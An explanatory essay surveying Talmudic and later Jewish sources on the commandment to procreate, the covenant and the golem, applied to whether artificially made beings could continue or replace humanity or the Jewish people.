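# Procreation, Covenant and the Golem: Jewish Sources on Artificial Successors

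## What are the procreation commandment, the covenant and the golem?

The procreation commandment is the duty to have children, which rabbinic law derives from the words "be fruitful and multiply" in Genesis. The covenant is a binding relationship between God and a people, with promises and duties. Jewish tradition tells of covenants with Noah, with Abraham and with the people of Israel at Mount Sinai. A golem is a human-shaped being that people make. In the classical texts, they make it from dust using holy names or letters.

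The procreation commandment, the covenant and the golem are separate topics in Jewish literature, but all three bear on the modern question of whether beings that people make, rather than beget, could carry on the Jewish people or humanity as a whole, or take its place. An artificial successor is a made being that someone proposes for that role.

### The texts

On the sixth day of creation, God makes human beings in his own image, blesses them and tells them, "Be fruitful, and multiply, and replenish the earth, and subdue it" (Genesis 1:28, in the translation Navon uses in *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*). God repeats the opening words to Noah and his sons after the flood, in Genesis 9. The verse appears to be a blessing, but the rabbis read it as a law and then had to work out how many children it requires and who must have them.

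The "image of God" in the same passage is the likeness to God that Genesis ascribes to human beings alone, and Jewish thinkers base the sanctity of human life on it. The Central Conference of American Rabbis' *A Statement of Principles for Reform Judaism* (1999) states that every human life is sacred because God creates every human being in that image. Interpreters have long disagreed about what the likeness consists of. A machine might conceivably share it if it lies in speech or reason, but not if it lies in something only God can give.

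In Jewish theology, as summarized in the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Judaism*, God makes a covenant with Abraham, later frees the people of Israel from slavery in Egypt, and gives them the Torah. God's promises to Abraham pass to his son Isaac and then to his grandson Jacob. When Jacob dreams of a stairway to the sky, God stands beside him and promises him the ground he is lying on. God adds, "Your descendants shall be as the dust of the earth", as translated in *The Potter*, a study sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts.

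The story of the man Rava made appears in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, remarks that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. In the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Zeira then tells him, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!" The story is brief and does not use the word "golem". The Aramaic has *gavra*, "man", and the English in Sefaria's *The Golem* adds "a golem". According to the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the first concrete attempts to make one came in the Middle Ages, from pious mystics in southern Germany who wanted to come closer to God and cared more about the procedure than about any use for the creature. The legends of a clay servant who runs amok in Prague date from the last two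 centuries or so.

### How Jewish law argues

Jewish law is called halakhah. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Halakhah* (1998) suggests translating the word as "the Way" because it covers much more than "law" usually does, including prayer and the Sabbath as well as contracts and theft. Jewish law has no parliament and, today, no supreme court. According to the University of Miami Law Library's research guide *Jewish Law*, a legal work gains authority when Jews accept it over a long period. Older sources often outrank newer ones, whereas American courts usually favor the newer source.

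Jewish law is based on the Torah, the five books of Moses, in which tradition counts 613 commandments. Tradition also holds that God gave an oral explanation along with the written text, so a verse alone seldom settles a legal point. In about 200 CE, Rabbi Judah ha-Nasi and his colleagues set down much of that oral law in the Mishnah, a collection of terse rulings and disputes. Rabbis in Babylonia and the Land of Israel then argued over the Mishnah for several centuries. Their recorded arguments, together with the Mishnah, form two Talmuds, one from each region. "The Talmud" nearly always means the Babylonian one.

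The debate over the commandment to have children is a fair example of how halakhic argument works. The verse gives no number. In the Mishnah, as the Posen Library's *Mishnah Yevamot* translates it, the school of Shammai requires two sons, while the school of Hillel requires a son and a daughter and cites Genesis 5:2: "Male and female He created them". The rabbis of the Talmud explain Shammai's view by pointing to Moses, who had two sons, as My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 62* recounts. In the passage as Sefaria prints it, each side then tries to show that the other's precedent was a special case. The objection to Hillel is that the first humans had to be a man and a woman to produce a second generation, so their example can't establish a rule. The objection to Shammai is that Moses acted on his own judgement when he separated from his wife, so his family is no model for anyone else. Anyone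 who wants to bring a robot under halakhah will have to argue in the same way.

The Talmud often leaves such disputes without a clear final rule, and it mixes legal and non-legal material. Codes extract the rules and organize them. Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher, arranged the whole law by subject in his *Mishneh Torah*. Joseph Karo completed the *Shulchan Aruch* in 1565, and with the glosses of Moses Isserles, who added the customs of German and Eastern European Jews, it remains the standard code. Rabbis usually address cases that no code foresaw in responsa, which are written answers to legal questions. According to the Miami guide, there are 300,000 known responsa and no complete list of the books that contain them.

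Rabbis distinguish law with the force of the Torah, which nobody may change, from law made by rabbis, which later rabbis may in principle amend. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on which kind of law imposes a duty. Rabbis also commonly disagree. J. David Bleich, an Orthodox authority on law and medicine, writes in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* that two scholars can derive opposite conclusions from the same sources and both conclusions are Torah, though practice needs rules for choosing between them. A lone opinion about artificial people may therefore be a respectable part of Jewish law even if nobody follows it.

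### Why a story weighs less than a ruling

The story of Rava's man belongs to aggadah, the non-legal part of rabbinic literature, which includes stories, ethics and theology. Schiffman (1991), in *Halakhah and Aggadah*, gives a historical reason why aggadah has less legal authority. The rabbis at first held conflicting positions on both law and aggadah. People had to know what the law required, so a long process of decision produced a settled set of norms by the Middle Ages. Aggadah went through no such process, so contradictory stories remain and a Jew may disagree with any of them.

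The rabbis still valued stories. COJS's *Jerusalem Talmud Horayot 3:5 (48c)* translates a passage that compares the master of legal study to a traveller with gold bars and the master of aggadah to one with small change. In a strange town, the first traveller cannot buy anything with the gold.

Medieval rabbis disagreed about how much less authority rabbinic stories, or aggadah, have than laws. The Geonim, who headed the Babylonian academies from the seventh to the eleventh century, treated aggadah as informed opinion. "We rely on these interpretations only when they are reasonable", wrote one of them, Samuel ben Hofni, in the translation that Simon-Shoshan gives in *What is Aggada?*. His son-in-law Hai Gaon gave the stories slightly more weight. Bazak, in *"Peshat" and "Derash"*, quotes him as holding that stories in the Talmud deserve more effort to understand than stories outside it, but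 that even those should not be relied on. Rashi, the standard commentator on the Talmud, and the school that followed him in France and Germany are known for the opposite view, that the Talmud's stories are as true and as normative as its laws. Maimonides despised both those who read the stories literally and believed them and those who read them literally and scoffed. He thought the sages were speaking in riddles when they told of impossible things.

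Samuel ben Hofni did not believe that a medium had really raised the ghost of the prophet Samuel, whatever the Talmud suggested, because it ran counter to reason. One of the Talmudic pages Bazak cites for the ghost is Sanhedrin 65b, where Rava also makes a man. A reader who shares Samuel ben Hofni's approach could dismiss the man along with the ghost, while one who follows Rashi has to accept that Rava made him. Even then, the passage gives no rule on whether Rava had the right to make the man or Zeira the right to destroy him. Later jurists still based legal arguments on it, so it needs careful handling.

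The modern Jewish movements differ over how binding these sources are. According to My Jewish Learning's *Orthodox Judaism*, Orthodox Jews hold that the Torah and the oral law are divine and obligatory for all Jews today, and they resist the idea that changed circumstances can change a biblical command. Conservative Judaism holds halakhah indispensable but lets its rabbis change it by considered decision, with the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, according to My Jewish Learning's extract from *Emet Ve-Emunah* (1988), the movement's statement of principles. Reform Judaism, according to the Central Conference of American Rabbis, is committed to studying all the commandments and to fulfilling those "that address us as individuals and as a community". Rabbis of all three movements write responsa, so their answers to the same question about an artificial being could differ in how binding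 they are as well as in content.

### Humanity and Israel, continuing and replacing

God speaks the words of Genesis 1:28 to the first man and woman, long before Israel exists, but makes the promise in Jacob's dream to one family. Whether something could continue humanity is therefore a different question from whether it could continue Israel. If the Jewish people died out, nearly all of humanity would remain, but the promise to Jacob would be in serious doubt. People who write about machines as humanity's heirs tend to consider only the question about humanity.

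Rabbinic law calls a non-Jew a Noahide, someone who must keep the laws that God gave to Noah's descendants. An artificial being could conceivably count as a Noahide, and so have a part in humanity's future, without belonging to the people of Israel. It is stranger to imagine a rabbinic court accepting as a Jew a being that nobody would call human. The idea is not quite absurd, because Israel has long accepted converts, but that does not settle whether something not born of a woman could convert.

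Continuing a community also differs from replacing it. A community continues when its later members carry on its life and belong to the same community as the earlier ones. It is replaced when others take its place after it has gone. Over a century, a community's children do both. Converts continue Israel without replacing anyone, while an invading population may replace the locals without continuing their community. A civilisation of machines that outlived humanity would certainly have replaced it, but whether it had continued humanity would be disputed. Even if it had, that would not give anyone permission to bring the replacement about, because accepting new members into a community does not mean agreeing to get rid of the existing ones.

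### Three tests for a made being

Jewish law has no section on artificial successors, so discussions of them must rely on its existing categories, mainly the commandment to procreate, the covenant and the golem.

1. Does making the being count as having a child? This concerns the maker, who either has or has not fulfilled the procreation commandment.
2. Is the being a person in law? If it is, destroying it may be murder, and it may have duties of its own.
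3. Can the being belong to the covenant? For Israel that means asking whether it could be a Jew by descent or conversion, and whether it could count, for instance, in a minyan, the quorum of ten adult Jews for certain prayers.

A being can pass one test and fail another. A neighbour's baby is a person and may be a Jew, but its birth does not fulfil the commandment to procreate for the childless couple next door. A Noahide is a person in law but not a party to the covenant at Sinai. A being that fails the test of personhood probably could not join that covenant, because members take on duties and so must be capable of having them. This conclusion is inferred from the concepts and does not come from a ruling.

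The tests also matter differently for the two communities. Humanity's continuation depends mostly on personhood, and Israel's on the covenant. The test about children decides little about survival. Every couple could do what the law requires and the population could still shrink, and a made being could be a worthy heir even if its maker fulfilled no commandment by making it. Even if a being passed all three tests, that would not settle whether replacement is ethical.

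### What the older texts do not ask

Nobody in the Torah, the Mishnah or the Talmud asks whether made beings could succeed humanity or Israel. In the Talmud, Rava wonders whether the righteous could create a world, and he makes one man who cannot answer a greeting, but the text does not discuss what a world full of such men would amount to. Any answer for the present therefore has to be partly constructed. The following sections attribute direct claims to their sources and inferences to the later authorities who drew them, and they use "would" or "could" for conclusions that need a further step of argument.

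The verse in Genesis says "Be fruitful and multiply" but gives no reason. Maimonides, in the passage that Sefaria's *Commandment 57* translates, explains that God commanded it "with the intention of preserving the species." One could argue that beings which preserved human languages, laws and memories would serve the same intention, but no one has ruled this way, and Maimonides' wording counts against it because he refers to preserving the species.

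## What does the commandment to be fruitful and multiply require, and whom does it bind?

Maimonides thought God gave the commandment so that the species would survive, but the duty falls on individuals. The rabbis therefore had to decide when a person has fulfilled it, and they also had to decide whether it binds women and non-Jews. Anyone who claims to have fulfilled it by making a being instead of begetting one must account for those rulings.

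### From a blessing to a law

Walter Jacob, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, observes that God also tells the fish and the birds to be fruitful and multiply, though no one treats those words as a commandment that animals can break. According to Jacob, who writes as a Reform rabbi, rabbinic Judaism based the duty on the similar words that God speaks to Noah after the flood. The medieval commentator Nahmanides, in a comment that appears in hebrewbible.app's *Commentaire sur La Genèse 9:7*, likewise reads the words as a blessing when God first speaks them and a commandment when he repeats them to Noah. The division is not strict, since the rabbis of the Mishnah and Talmud also argue about the commandment from the wording of the earlier verse, Genesis 1:28.

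Ynetnews notes that the sages limited the blessing by making it a commandment. A man bound by a commandment needs to know when he has fulfilled it, while a blessing can continue indefinitely.

### How many children are enough

In the Mishnah, the school of Shammai requires two sons and the school of Hillel requires a son and a daughter, but not every rabbi remembered the dispute that way. Sefaria's text of Yevamot 62a includes two different reports by Rabbi Natan, both from baraitot, which are teachings from the period of the Mishnah that its editors left out. In one, the school of Shammai requires two sons and two daughters. Rav Huna, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, traced this to an extra word in Genesis 4:2, which he took as a hint that Cain and Abel each had a twin sister. Eve later calls her next son, Seth, a replacement for Abel, so four children seemed to be the minimum. The other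 rabbis thought Eve was just grateful for another child.

In Rabbi Natan's other report, the school of Shammai requires a son and a daughter, while the school of Hillel requires only one or the other. Rava, the rabbi who makes a man in the golem story, explained the lenient view by citing Isaiah 45:18, in which God did not create the earth to be a waste but "formed it to be inhabited", since even one child makes the earth more inhabited.

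The Jerusalem Talmud also interprets Hillel's school leniently. One tractate of the Mishnah lists the unusual disputes in which Shammai's school is the more permissive. If Hillel's school had required one child of each sex, a father of two sons would have satisfied Shammai's school but not Hillel's, and the dispute would belong on the list. According to the outline on Dafyomi.co.il, a Talmud study site, Rabbi Bun concludes from its absence that Hillel's school accepts even a son and a daughter, and so certainly accepts two sons.

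Rabbi Joshua set a stricter standard than the others, teaching that a man who had children in his youth should have more in old age. He based this on Ecclesiastes 11:6, which tells the farmer to sow in both the morning and the evening because he can't know which seed will do well. The Talmud notes that the Mishnah does not follow him.

The Mishnah also covers childless marriages. After ten years the husband "may not abstain" any longer (Posen Library translation) and has to try to have children with someone else. If he divorces his wife, she may remarry, and her new husband also gets ten years. *Procreation in Halakhah and Aggada* (Strauch Schick, 2022) reproduces a passage from the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, that cites a hint of the ten years in Abraham's story. The Tosefta excludes from the count any time when either spouse was ill or the husband was in prison or overseas.

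Ten Minutes of Talmud's *Halakhic Rabbit Hole (#1)* (2017) translates a ruling by the Babylonian rabbi Samuel that even a man with several children may not remain without a wife, because Genesis 2:18 says it is not good for man to be alone. The rabbis could therefore separate companionship from procreation, and a machine that kept someone company would count as companionship at best.

### When the children have died

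Rav Huna held that a man who had the children the law requires had fulfilled the commandment even if they later died. Rabbi Yohanan, the leading teacher in the Land of Israel at about the same time, held that their deaths left it unfulfilled.

Rav Huna relied on a saying of Rav Assi that the Messiah will not come until all the souls in *Guf* have been used up. The word means "body", but the older translation in *Yebamoth 62* leaves it untranslated, as though it were the name of the place where unborn souls wait. On this account a birth serves its purpose at once, because a soul has come into the world and the child's death does not return it to *Guf*. Peninei Halakha's *Having a Son and a Daughter*, a modern Orthodox treatment, adds that even a very short life has value and brings redemption closer.

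Rabbi Yohanan based his ruling on the verse in Isaiah that God formed the earth to be inhabited, since dead children do not inhabit it. According to Peninei Halakha, he had buried all his children, so under his own ruling he had not fulfilled the commandment.

The Talmud's editors test Rav Huna's view against two baraitot. The first says that grandchildren are considered like children, a rule that would be pointless if children counted even after death. His defenders reply that grandchildren may be needed to make up the required number, for example when a man has only a son and that son has a daughter. The second baraita adds that if one of the children died, or turned out to be a eunuch, the father has not fulfilled the commandment. The editors find no reply and declare Rav Huna refuted.

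Rav Huna and Rabbi Yohanan both require that a child be born, but they disagree about whether the father's offspring must survive. For Rav Huna, he fulfills the commandment at the birth, and nothing afterwards can undo that. For Rabbi Yohanan, his offspring must go on living, so he may no longer fulfill it if his child dies of a fever that nobody could have prevented. One can describe this as a choice between an act and a result, though the Talmud doesn't use those labels and "act" fits Rav Huna's view only loosely. He gives no credit for trying, so a man who spends thirty years hoping for a child without having one fails on his view too.

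The clause about the eunuch goes further than Rabbi Yohanan's stated reason. A living eunuch inhabits the earth like anyone else, yet he does not count towards his father's duty. So the baraita seems to require children who can have children themselves.

### Grandchildren, converts and slaves

If the children have died, grandchildren can take their place, but the rabbis disagreed about which ones. On Yevamot 62b, Abaye, a Babylonian rabbi who often debated Rava, accepted a son's son, a daughter's daughter or a daughter's son, but not a son's daughter. Rava replied that the law requires only an inhabited earth, so all four count. The Jerusalem Talmud excludes both a son's daughter and a daughter's son.

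The editors report that, even under Rava's generous standard, everyone agrees that two grandchildren from the same child, even a boy and a girl, do not make up for the other child's lack of descendants. This rule makes sense if each of the two required children has to be continued separately, but not if the aim is simply to have more people on earth, since the number of grandchildren is the same either way. Someone then objects that Rav Sheshet, when colleagues urged him to marry and have sons, had answered that his daughter's sons were his sons. The editors reply that he was putting them off, and that he had in fact become impotent because Rav Huna's lectures went on so long with no chance to relieve himself.

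The editors find proof in the family lists of Chronicles that grandchildren count as children. They also reject a proof from Laban's words to his son-in-law Jacob, "the children are my children", because Laban goes on to say that the flocks are his flocks. He cannot be claiming kinship with the flocks, so the editors take him to mean only that Jacob got both the children and the flocks from him.

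Rabbi Yohanan and his colleague Resh Lakish disagreed about whether a man who has children as a gentile and then becomes a Jew has already fulfilled the commandment. Rabbi Yohanan said he has, because he has children. Resh Lakish said he has not, because a convert is like a newborn child and has no legal connection to his earlier family. They disagreed in the same way about inheritance. Resh Lakish would give a firstborn's double portion to the first son born after the conversion, and Rabbi Yohanan would not, since the father already had a first child.

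Rabbi Yohanan's two rulings are consistent. He discounts children who have died and counts children born before the man's conversion, and in both cases he seems to be asking which children are alive now. Resh Lakish agrees that gentiles have family lineage while they are gentiles, but he holds that conversion cuts the legal tie between a man and his earlier children. Neither rabbi suggests that a man could fulfil the duty through children who were never his.

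Rav, the founder of the academy that Rav Huna later led, says everyone agrees that a Jewish owner's non-Jewish slave has no lineage at all. Someone objects that the Bible mentions a slave's fifteen "sons". The editors answer that this is like calling a bullock the son of a bull, since the word can describe offspring without creating a legal relationship. The passage is ugly, comparing slaves with donkeys, and it shows that for these rabbis biological descent was not enough to establish lineage.

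### Why the duty fell on men

According to the Mishnah, the commandment binds men but not women. Rabbi Yohanan ben Beroka, a sage of the early second century, disagrees. The plain wording of the commandment supports him, because God blesses "them" and speaks to "them", the man and the woman together.

In Sefaria's text of Yevamot 65b, the majority bases its proof on the verse's next words, "fill the land and conquer it". The majority reasons that men conquer and women don't, so God must have been addressing men. Someone objects that the verb is plural, and Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak answers that the Torah spells it without one letter, which allows a singular reading. Rav Joseph prefers Genesis 35:11, where God says "be fruitful and multiply" in the singular. But God is speaking to Jacob alone there, so the grammar proves very little.

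Later readers looked for better reasons. The *Meshekh Hokhmah*, a Torah commentary explained in Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, holds that God commanded both Adam and Eve, but after the flood addressed only Noah and his sons. It connects the change with the danger childbirth could pose to a woman's life, and adds that women generally want children without a command. In *Equals in Eden*, Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2018) calls danger the most convincing explanation but points out a weakness in it. If men have the duty and also have power over their wives, a husband could disregard the risk to his wife to fulfill his duty.

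The Talmud tells of Yehudit, the wife of Rabbi Hiyya, who suffered terribly in childbirth. She disguised herself, went to her husband and asked whether a woman is commanded to procreate. He said no, so she drank a potion that made her infertile. When he found out, he said he wished she had given him one more pair of twins. The Tosefta forbids women as well as men to drink such a potion, so whether she was allowed to drink it depended on which teaching her husband followed.

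Two rabbis disagreed about whether the law follows Yohanan ben Beroka. When a colleague reported that Rabbi Yohanan had ruled in Ben Beroka's favour, two of Rabbi Yohanan's students turned their faces away, which the editors take as polite disbelief. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Elazar reports a similar ruling by Rabbi Hanina, and Rabbi Ba bar Zabda replies that he was there and that Rabbi Hanina said something narrower. Later codes put the duty on men.

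Women could still ask a court for a divorce in order to have children. A wife with a childless husband asked Rabbi Ami for a divorce with the payment due under her marriage contract. He sent her away because the commandment did not bind her. She asked what would become of her in old age, and he said that in such a case the court certainly compels the husband. Another woman told Rav Nahman that she needed "a staff for her hand and a hoe for her burial", meaning children to support her and bury her, and she won too. Both women based their claims on what children do for a parent rather than on the commandment.

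### The slave who could not marry

Isaiah's verse matters most in the case of a slave with two owners, one of whom has freed his half. In Hadran's *Gittin 41*, which translates Mishnah Gittin 4:5, the school of Hillel proposes that he alternate days, working one for his remaining master and the next for himself. The school of Shammai answers that this solves the master's problem but not the slave's. He can't marry a slave woman because he is half free, or a free woman because he is half slave. Yet the world was created only for procreation, they argue, quoting Isaiah: "He formed it to be inhabited". A court must therefore compel the master to free him, and the slave signs a note for half his value. In a rare concession, the school of Hillel accepted this ruling.

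Mishnah Yomit recounts that the Tosafists, the medieval French and German commentators on the Talmud, asked why Shammai's school did not quote "be fruitful and multiply". Nefesh's *Sexuality Beyond Procreation* summarises an answer from Moses Sofer, the Hungarian rabbi known as the Hatam Sofer. He explained that the rabbis would not make one man give up his property merely so that another could perform a personal commandment, so they needed a broader interest, which they found in Isaiah.

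That broader interest is the duty to settle the world. In the slave's case, it gives a court a reason to act against a third party, whereas the procreation commandment binds the man himself. The two overlap, though, because Rabbi Yohanan and Rava also use Isaiah's verse about the whole earth to judge whether a father has fulfilled the commandment.

Yevamot cites a similar case, in which a court forced the owner of a half-freed woman to free her, as evidence that the commandment binds women too. Rav Nahman bar Yitzhak replies that the court acted instead because men were taking advantage of her.

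### Does it bind humanity or only Israel?

The rabbis of the Talmud conclude, through a long argument, that the commandment to be fruitful and multiply binds only Jews, even though God addresses it to Noah, the ancestor of everyone alive.

In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 59*, Rabbi Yosei son of Rabbi Hanina says that a commandment God gave to Noah's descendants and repeated at Sinai binds Jews and non-Jews alike, while one he did not repeat binds only Jews. The editors acknowledge that this sounds backwards, but answer that nothing is forbidden to a non-Jew and permitted to a Jew, so a commandment cannot have lapsed for Israel while staying in force for everybody else.

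An objector then raises procreation as a counterexample. God gave the commandment to Noah in Genesis 9:7 and seems to have repeated it at Sinai, when he told the men to return to their tents and their wives after a period of separation. By the rule it should bind everyone, but the objector says it binds only Israel. The editors answer that the verse about the tents instead teaches that when a court forbids something by a vote, only another vote can permit it again. The verse therefore does not count as a repetition, and the commandment binds only Israel.

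The Tosafists noticed that the objector assumes, without proof, that God's words to Noah no longer bind non-Jews. Procreation is not among the seven Noahide laws, but the rabbis had already explained that the list leaves out positive commands, so its absence is not evidence that non-Jews are exempt. In Rabbi Michael Abraham's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, a correspondent quotes this puzzle and wonders whether a duty to perform a specific act, like taking up the palm branch on the festival of Sukkot, should be treated differently here from another kind of duty.

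A passage in Yevamot suggests the opposite. When the editors explain why Rabbi Yohanan counts the convert's earlier children, they remark that gentiles too were subject to the commandment "from the outset". If this meant only before Sinai, it would do little to explain the case of a convert who lived long after. Rabbi Yohanan's own reason was only that the man had children, which holds whether or not he was bound by the commandment at the time.

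Later authorities still disagreed about whether the commandment binds non-Jews. According to a questioner in Yeshiva.co's *Ask the Rabbi*, Maimonides leaves procreation out of his laws for non-Jews, while several others hold that it binds them. Sforno, a Renaissance Italian commentator, read God's words to Noah as an order both to increase the human population and not to reduce it, though a comment on a verse is weaker evidence than a ruling.

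On the view in Sanhedrin, a childless non-Jewish couple has broken no commandment, and "be fruitful and multiply" cannot by itself show that humanity has a duty to continue through its children. Isaiah offers a better Jewish source for that duty, because he speaks of the earth and mentions no particular people. On the other view, the commandment obliges every man on earth to help keep humanity going.

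### Ben Azzai's excuse

Yevamot 63b collects some of the harshest statements about men who do not have children. One sage says that such a man is like a murderer, because the verse about bloodshed in Genesis 9 comes just before "be fruitful and multiply". Rabbi Jacob says that he diminishes the image of God. Simeon ben Azzai, a scholar of the early second century, says that he does both. His colleagues told ben Azzai, who was unmarried, that he preached well but did not practise what he preached. He replied, in Sefaria's translation, "What shall I do?", and explained that his soul longed for the Torah and that others could sustain the world.

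Lauterbach, in *The fetus and fertility*, thinks Ben Azzai accepted the duty but believed himself exempt. Lauterbach contrasts him with Paul, who wished everyone could be single as he was, whereas Ben Azzai never recommended his way of life to anybody else. According to Israel National News' *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the later law was decided in line with Ben Azzai's example.

Ben Azzai's excuse works only while few people use it, because it relies on others having children. Abraham, who teaches Talmud and philosophy, compares the charge of bloodshed with Kant's categorical imperative, the test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. One bachelor does not endanger humankind, but it would end if everyone stayed single.

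### A made being offered as a child

Suppose a childless Jewish man builds a being that walks, talks and answers to a name, calls it his child and claims to have fulfilled the commandment. None of the rabbis above considered such a claim, so what follows extends their reasons to a new case. Adoption, insemination and cloning raise their own questions, but this case differs from all three because it involves no human egg or sperm.

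Hillel's school requires a man to have a male and a female child, so making one artificial child would not be enough. It's also unclear what "male" and "female" would mean for a manufactured body. The rabbis cite Adam and Eve for the number and sex of the children. Although God made Adam and Eve without birth, the rabbis don't suggest that a man could make children the same way.

On Rav Huna's view, building an artificial being would fulfill the commandment only if a soul from Guf had entered it. The builder has no way to show that one has, and nothing in Rav Assi's saying implies that souls enter things people build. If one did, however, the builder would have fulfilled the commandment even if the being broke down the next morning.

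Rabbi Yohanan would want an artificial creation to last, and a durable machine might do so better than a fragile child. But if a living son who is a eunuch does not count because he cannot have children, a machine that cannot have them probably would not count either. The builder may reply that his machine can build others. He would then have to explain why a copy counts as a grandchild, and even if it does, any number of copies from one original would represent only one line.

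Resh Lakish and Rav would ask about kinship, which seems the hardest question to answer. In Rav's view, a slave's biological son had no legal father, so the builder can hardly get lineage from having designed something. He can call it his son as one calls a bullock the son of a bull, though the bull did beget the bullock. A better comparison is with Laban, who could truthfully say that the flocks came from him.

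Rava's standard is the most promising for the builder because it requires only an inhabited earth, so the case depends on what counts as inhabiting it. A passage on the next page of the Talmud, in Sefaria's text, suggests what would not count. God promises to be the God of Abraham and of his "seed after" him, and some sages ask where the Divine Presence would rest if there were no such seed: "On the trees and on the stones?" Trees and stones are already on the earth, but these sages plainly don't regard them as a substitute for descendants. A being that can talk is not a stone, but the builder would have to show that it is an inhabitant in the sense Isaiah meant, and even Rava counted only a man's own descendants.

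A machine might one day hold the arm of a woman like the one who came to Rav Nahman, and later dig her grave. If the court considered only those needs, she might have a weaker claim to a divorce. Even then, her husband would be no closer to fulfilling the commandment.

On the view in Sanhedrin, a builder who is not Jewish has no duty to procreate. A Jewish builder could still say that his machines help to sustain the world by growing its food and nursing its sick. Ben Azzai similarly said that his neighbours' children could sustain the world, but he offered this as a reason for not having any and did not claim that they were his.

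## Would Jewish sources allow humanity or the people of Israel to end?

Ben Azzai stayed single and trusted other people to sustain the world. In three other Talmudic stories, a rabbi under Roman persecution, a king of Judah and the father of Moses each think they have a good reason for nobody to have children, or for having none themselves.

### Rabbi Ishmael and the end of Abraham's line

The discussion in Bava Batra 60b begins with the many Jews who gave up meat and wine after the Romans destroyed the Second Temple in 70 CE, because priests had once offered both on the altar (Sefaria, *Bava Batra 60b:11-15*). Rabbi Joshua asked them whether they would give up bread too, since the meal offerings had also stopped. They said they could live on fruit. He pointed out that nobody brought the first fruits any more, and they said they could eat other kinds. Then he mentioned the water that priests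 used to pour on the altar, and they had no answer. Rabbi Joshua told them that they had to mourn, but not too much, because the sages don't impose a decree that most of the public can't bear. Instead, he said, a man should plaster his house but leave a small patch bare.

On the same page, Rabbi Ishmael ben Elisha considers a more drastic decree. Rome, "the wicked kingdom", was suppressing the Torah and the commandments and keeping Jews from circumcising their sons. He says that Jews should therefore, by right, decree that nobody marry or have children, so that Abraham's descendants would die out. But he says to "leave the Jews alone", because it is better for them to sin unwittingly than on purpose.

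The Temple's fall prompts only the remarks about meat and wine, not the saying about marriage. Torah In Motion's *Bava Batra 60* connects that saying with the emperor Hadrian's persecutions, some sixty years later, and suggests that life had become unbearable and the Jewish future bleak. The English translation on Sefaria adds a reason missing from the Hebrew, that dying out would be better than having uncircumcised sons. If Rabbi Ishmael was thinking of suffering, any persecuted people could reason as he did, but if he was thinking of circumcision, he doubted whether Abraham's line was worth continuing once it could not keep the covenant. His complaints against Rome are all about religious practice, which favors the second explanation.

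His reason for holding back is surprisingly weak. He thinks people would go on marrying anyway, and by calling them unwitting sinners he implies that they would be doing something wrong. He doesn't cite the commandment to procreate or God's promise to Jacob. This passage alone can't support a ban on ending the Jewish people. It is also no evidence about humanity, since the rest of the world would have kept having children.

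### Hezekiah's wicked son

In Hadran's *Berakhot 10*, King Hezekiah falls mortally ill, and the prophet Isaiah tells him that he will die and not live. The rabbis take the repetition to mean that he will lose both this world and the next. Hezekiah asks why he deserves this, and Isaiah answers that he has not tried to have children. Hezekiah explains that he foresaw, through divine inspiration, that his children would be wicked. Isaiah replies that God's secrets are not his concern, and that he should do what God commanded and let God do as he pleases.

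Hezekiah's forecast was correct. According to Israel National News's summary of the account in Kings, his son Manasseh worshipped idols and shed a great deal of innocent blood, until God sealed the decree to destroy the First Temple. Isaiah does not dispute the forecast, but he denies that even an accurate one excuses a man from the commandment to procreate.

Michael Abraham discusses two ways to understand Isaiah's rebuke of Hezekiah. Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of British-ruled Palestine, thought that Hezekiah must not break the royal line even if his heir was certain to be wicked, because the people would benefit in the long run. Jewish tradition expects the Messiah to come from that line, which did continue through Manasseh. On Kook's account, Isaiah is weighing consequences just as Hezekiah did, but over a longer period. On the other reading, the rebuke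 is a rule against deciding practical questions by metaphysical knowledge. Kook's explanation applies most naturally to kings, while the rule would apply to anyone who has the duty to have children.

Hezekiah then asks to marry Isaiah's daughter, hoping that their combined merit will bring him better children. Isaiah replies that God's decree is final. The king tells him to finish his prophecy and get out, citing a family tradition that a man should keep praying for mercy even with a sharp sword on his neck, and then recovers.

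Someone might extend Hezekiah's argument to humanity as a whole and say that people will do so much harm that they should leave the earth to better-behaved machines. Isaiah's answer would count against this argument even if the prediction were true. But it would apply only to those whom God commanded to have children, and the rabbis disagreed about whether that includes non-Jews.

### Miriam's answer to her father

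In Sefaria's text of Sotah 12a, Amram, the father of Moses, hears that Pharaoh has ordered the Egyptians to throw every newborn boy into the river. He gives up on having children, saying "We are laboring for nothing", and divorces his wife. Because he is the leading figure of his generation, the other men divorce their wives too.

Amram's daughter Miriam tells him that his decree is harsher than Pharaoh's because it condemns girls as well as boys. Pharaoh took away only this world, but Amram has also taken away the next, since children who are never born cannot enter it. She adds that Pharaoh's decree may fail because he is wicked, while Amram's will certainly succeed because he is righteous. Amram then remarries his wife, with Aaron and Miriam dancing in front of her, and the other men take back their wives.

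Her last argument works even for a reader who doesn't believe that God enforces the decrees of the righteous. A persecutor may lose power or miss some of the children, but a people that stops having children brings about its own end. The same argument applies to Rabbi Ishmael's reasoning, since Hadrian's successor, Antoninus Pius, allowed Jews to circumcise their sons again.

Miriam's stranger argument, about the next world, implies that a baby whom soldiers drown is better off than one who is never conceived. Rav Huna similarly credited a father with fulfilling the commandment to procreate through a child who had died. Without a world to come, Miriam's argument would be much weaker and Amram's complaint harder to answer.

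The rabbis add that Amram's wife was already three months pregnant with Moses when he took her back. The Egyptians counted nine months from the second wedding, so she could hide the baby for three months after the birth. Moses would therefore have been born even if Miriam had lost the argument, so she was pleading for other families' children.

### "Better not to have been created"

Miriam assumes that it is good for a child to be born, but the rabbis in Eruvin 13b (Sefaria) seem to disagree. The schools of Shammai and Hillel argue for two and a half years over whether it would have been better if God had never created man. They vote and conclude that it would have been, but add that now that man exists, he should examine his deeds.

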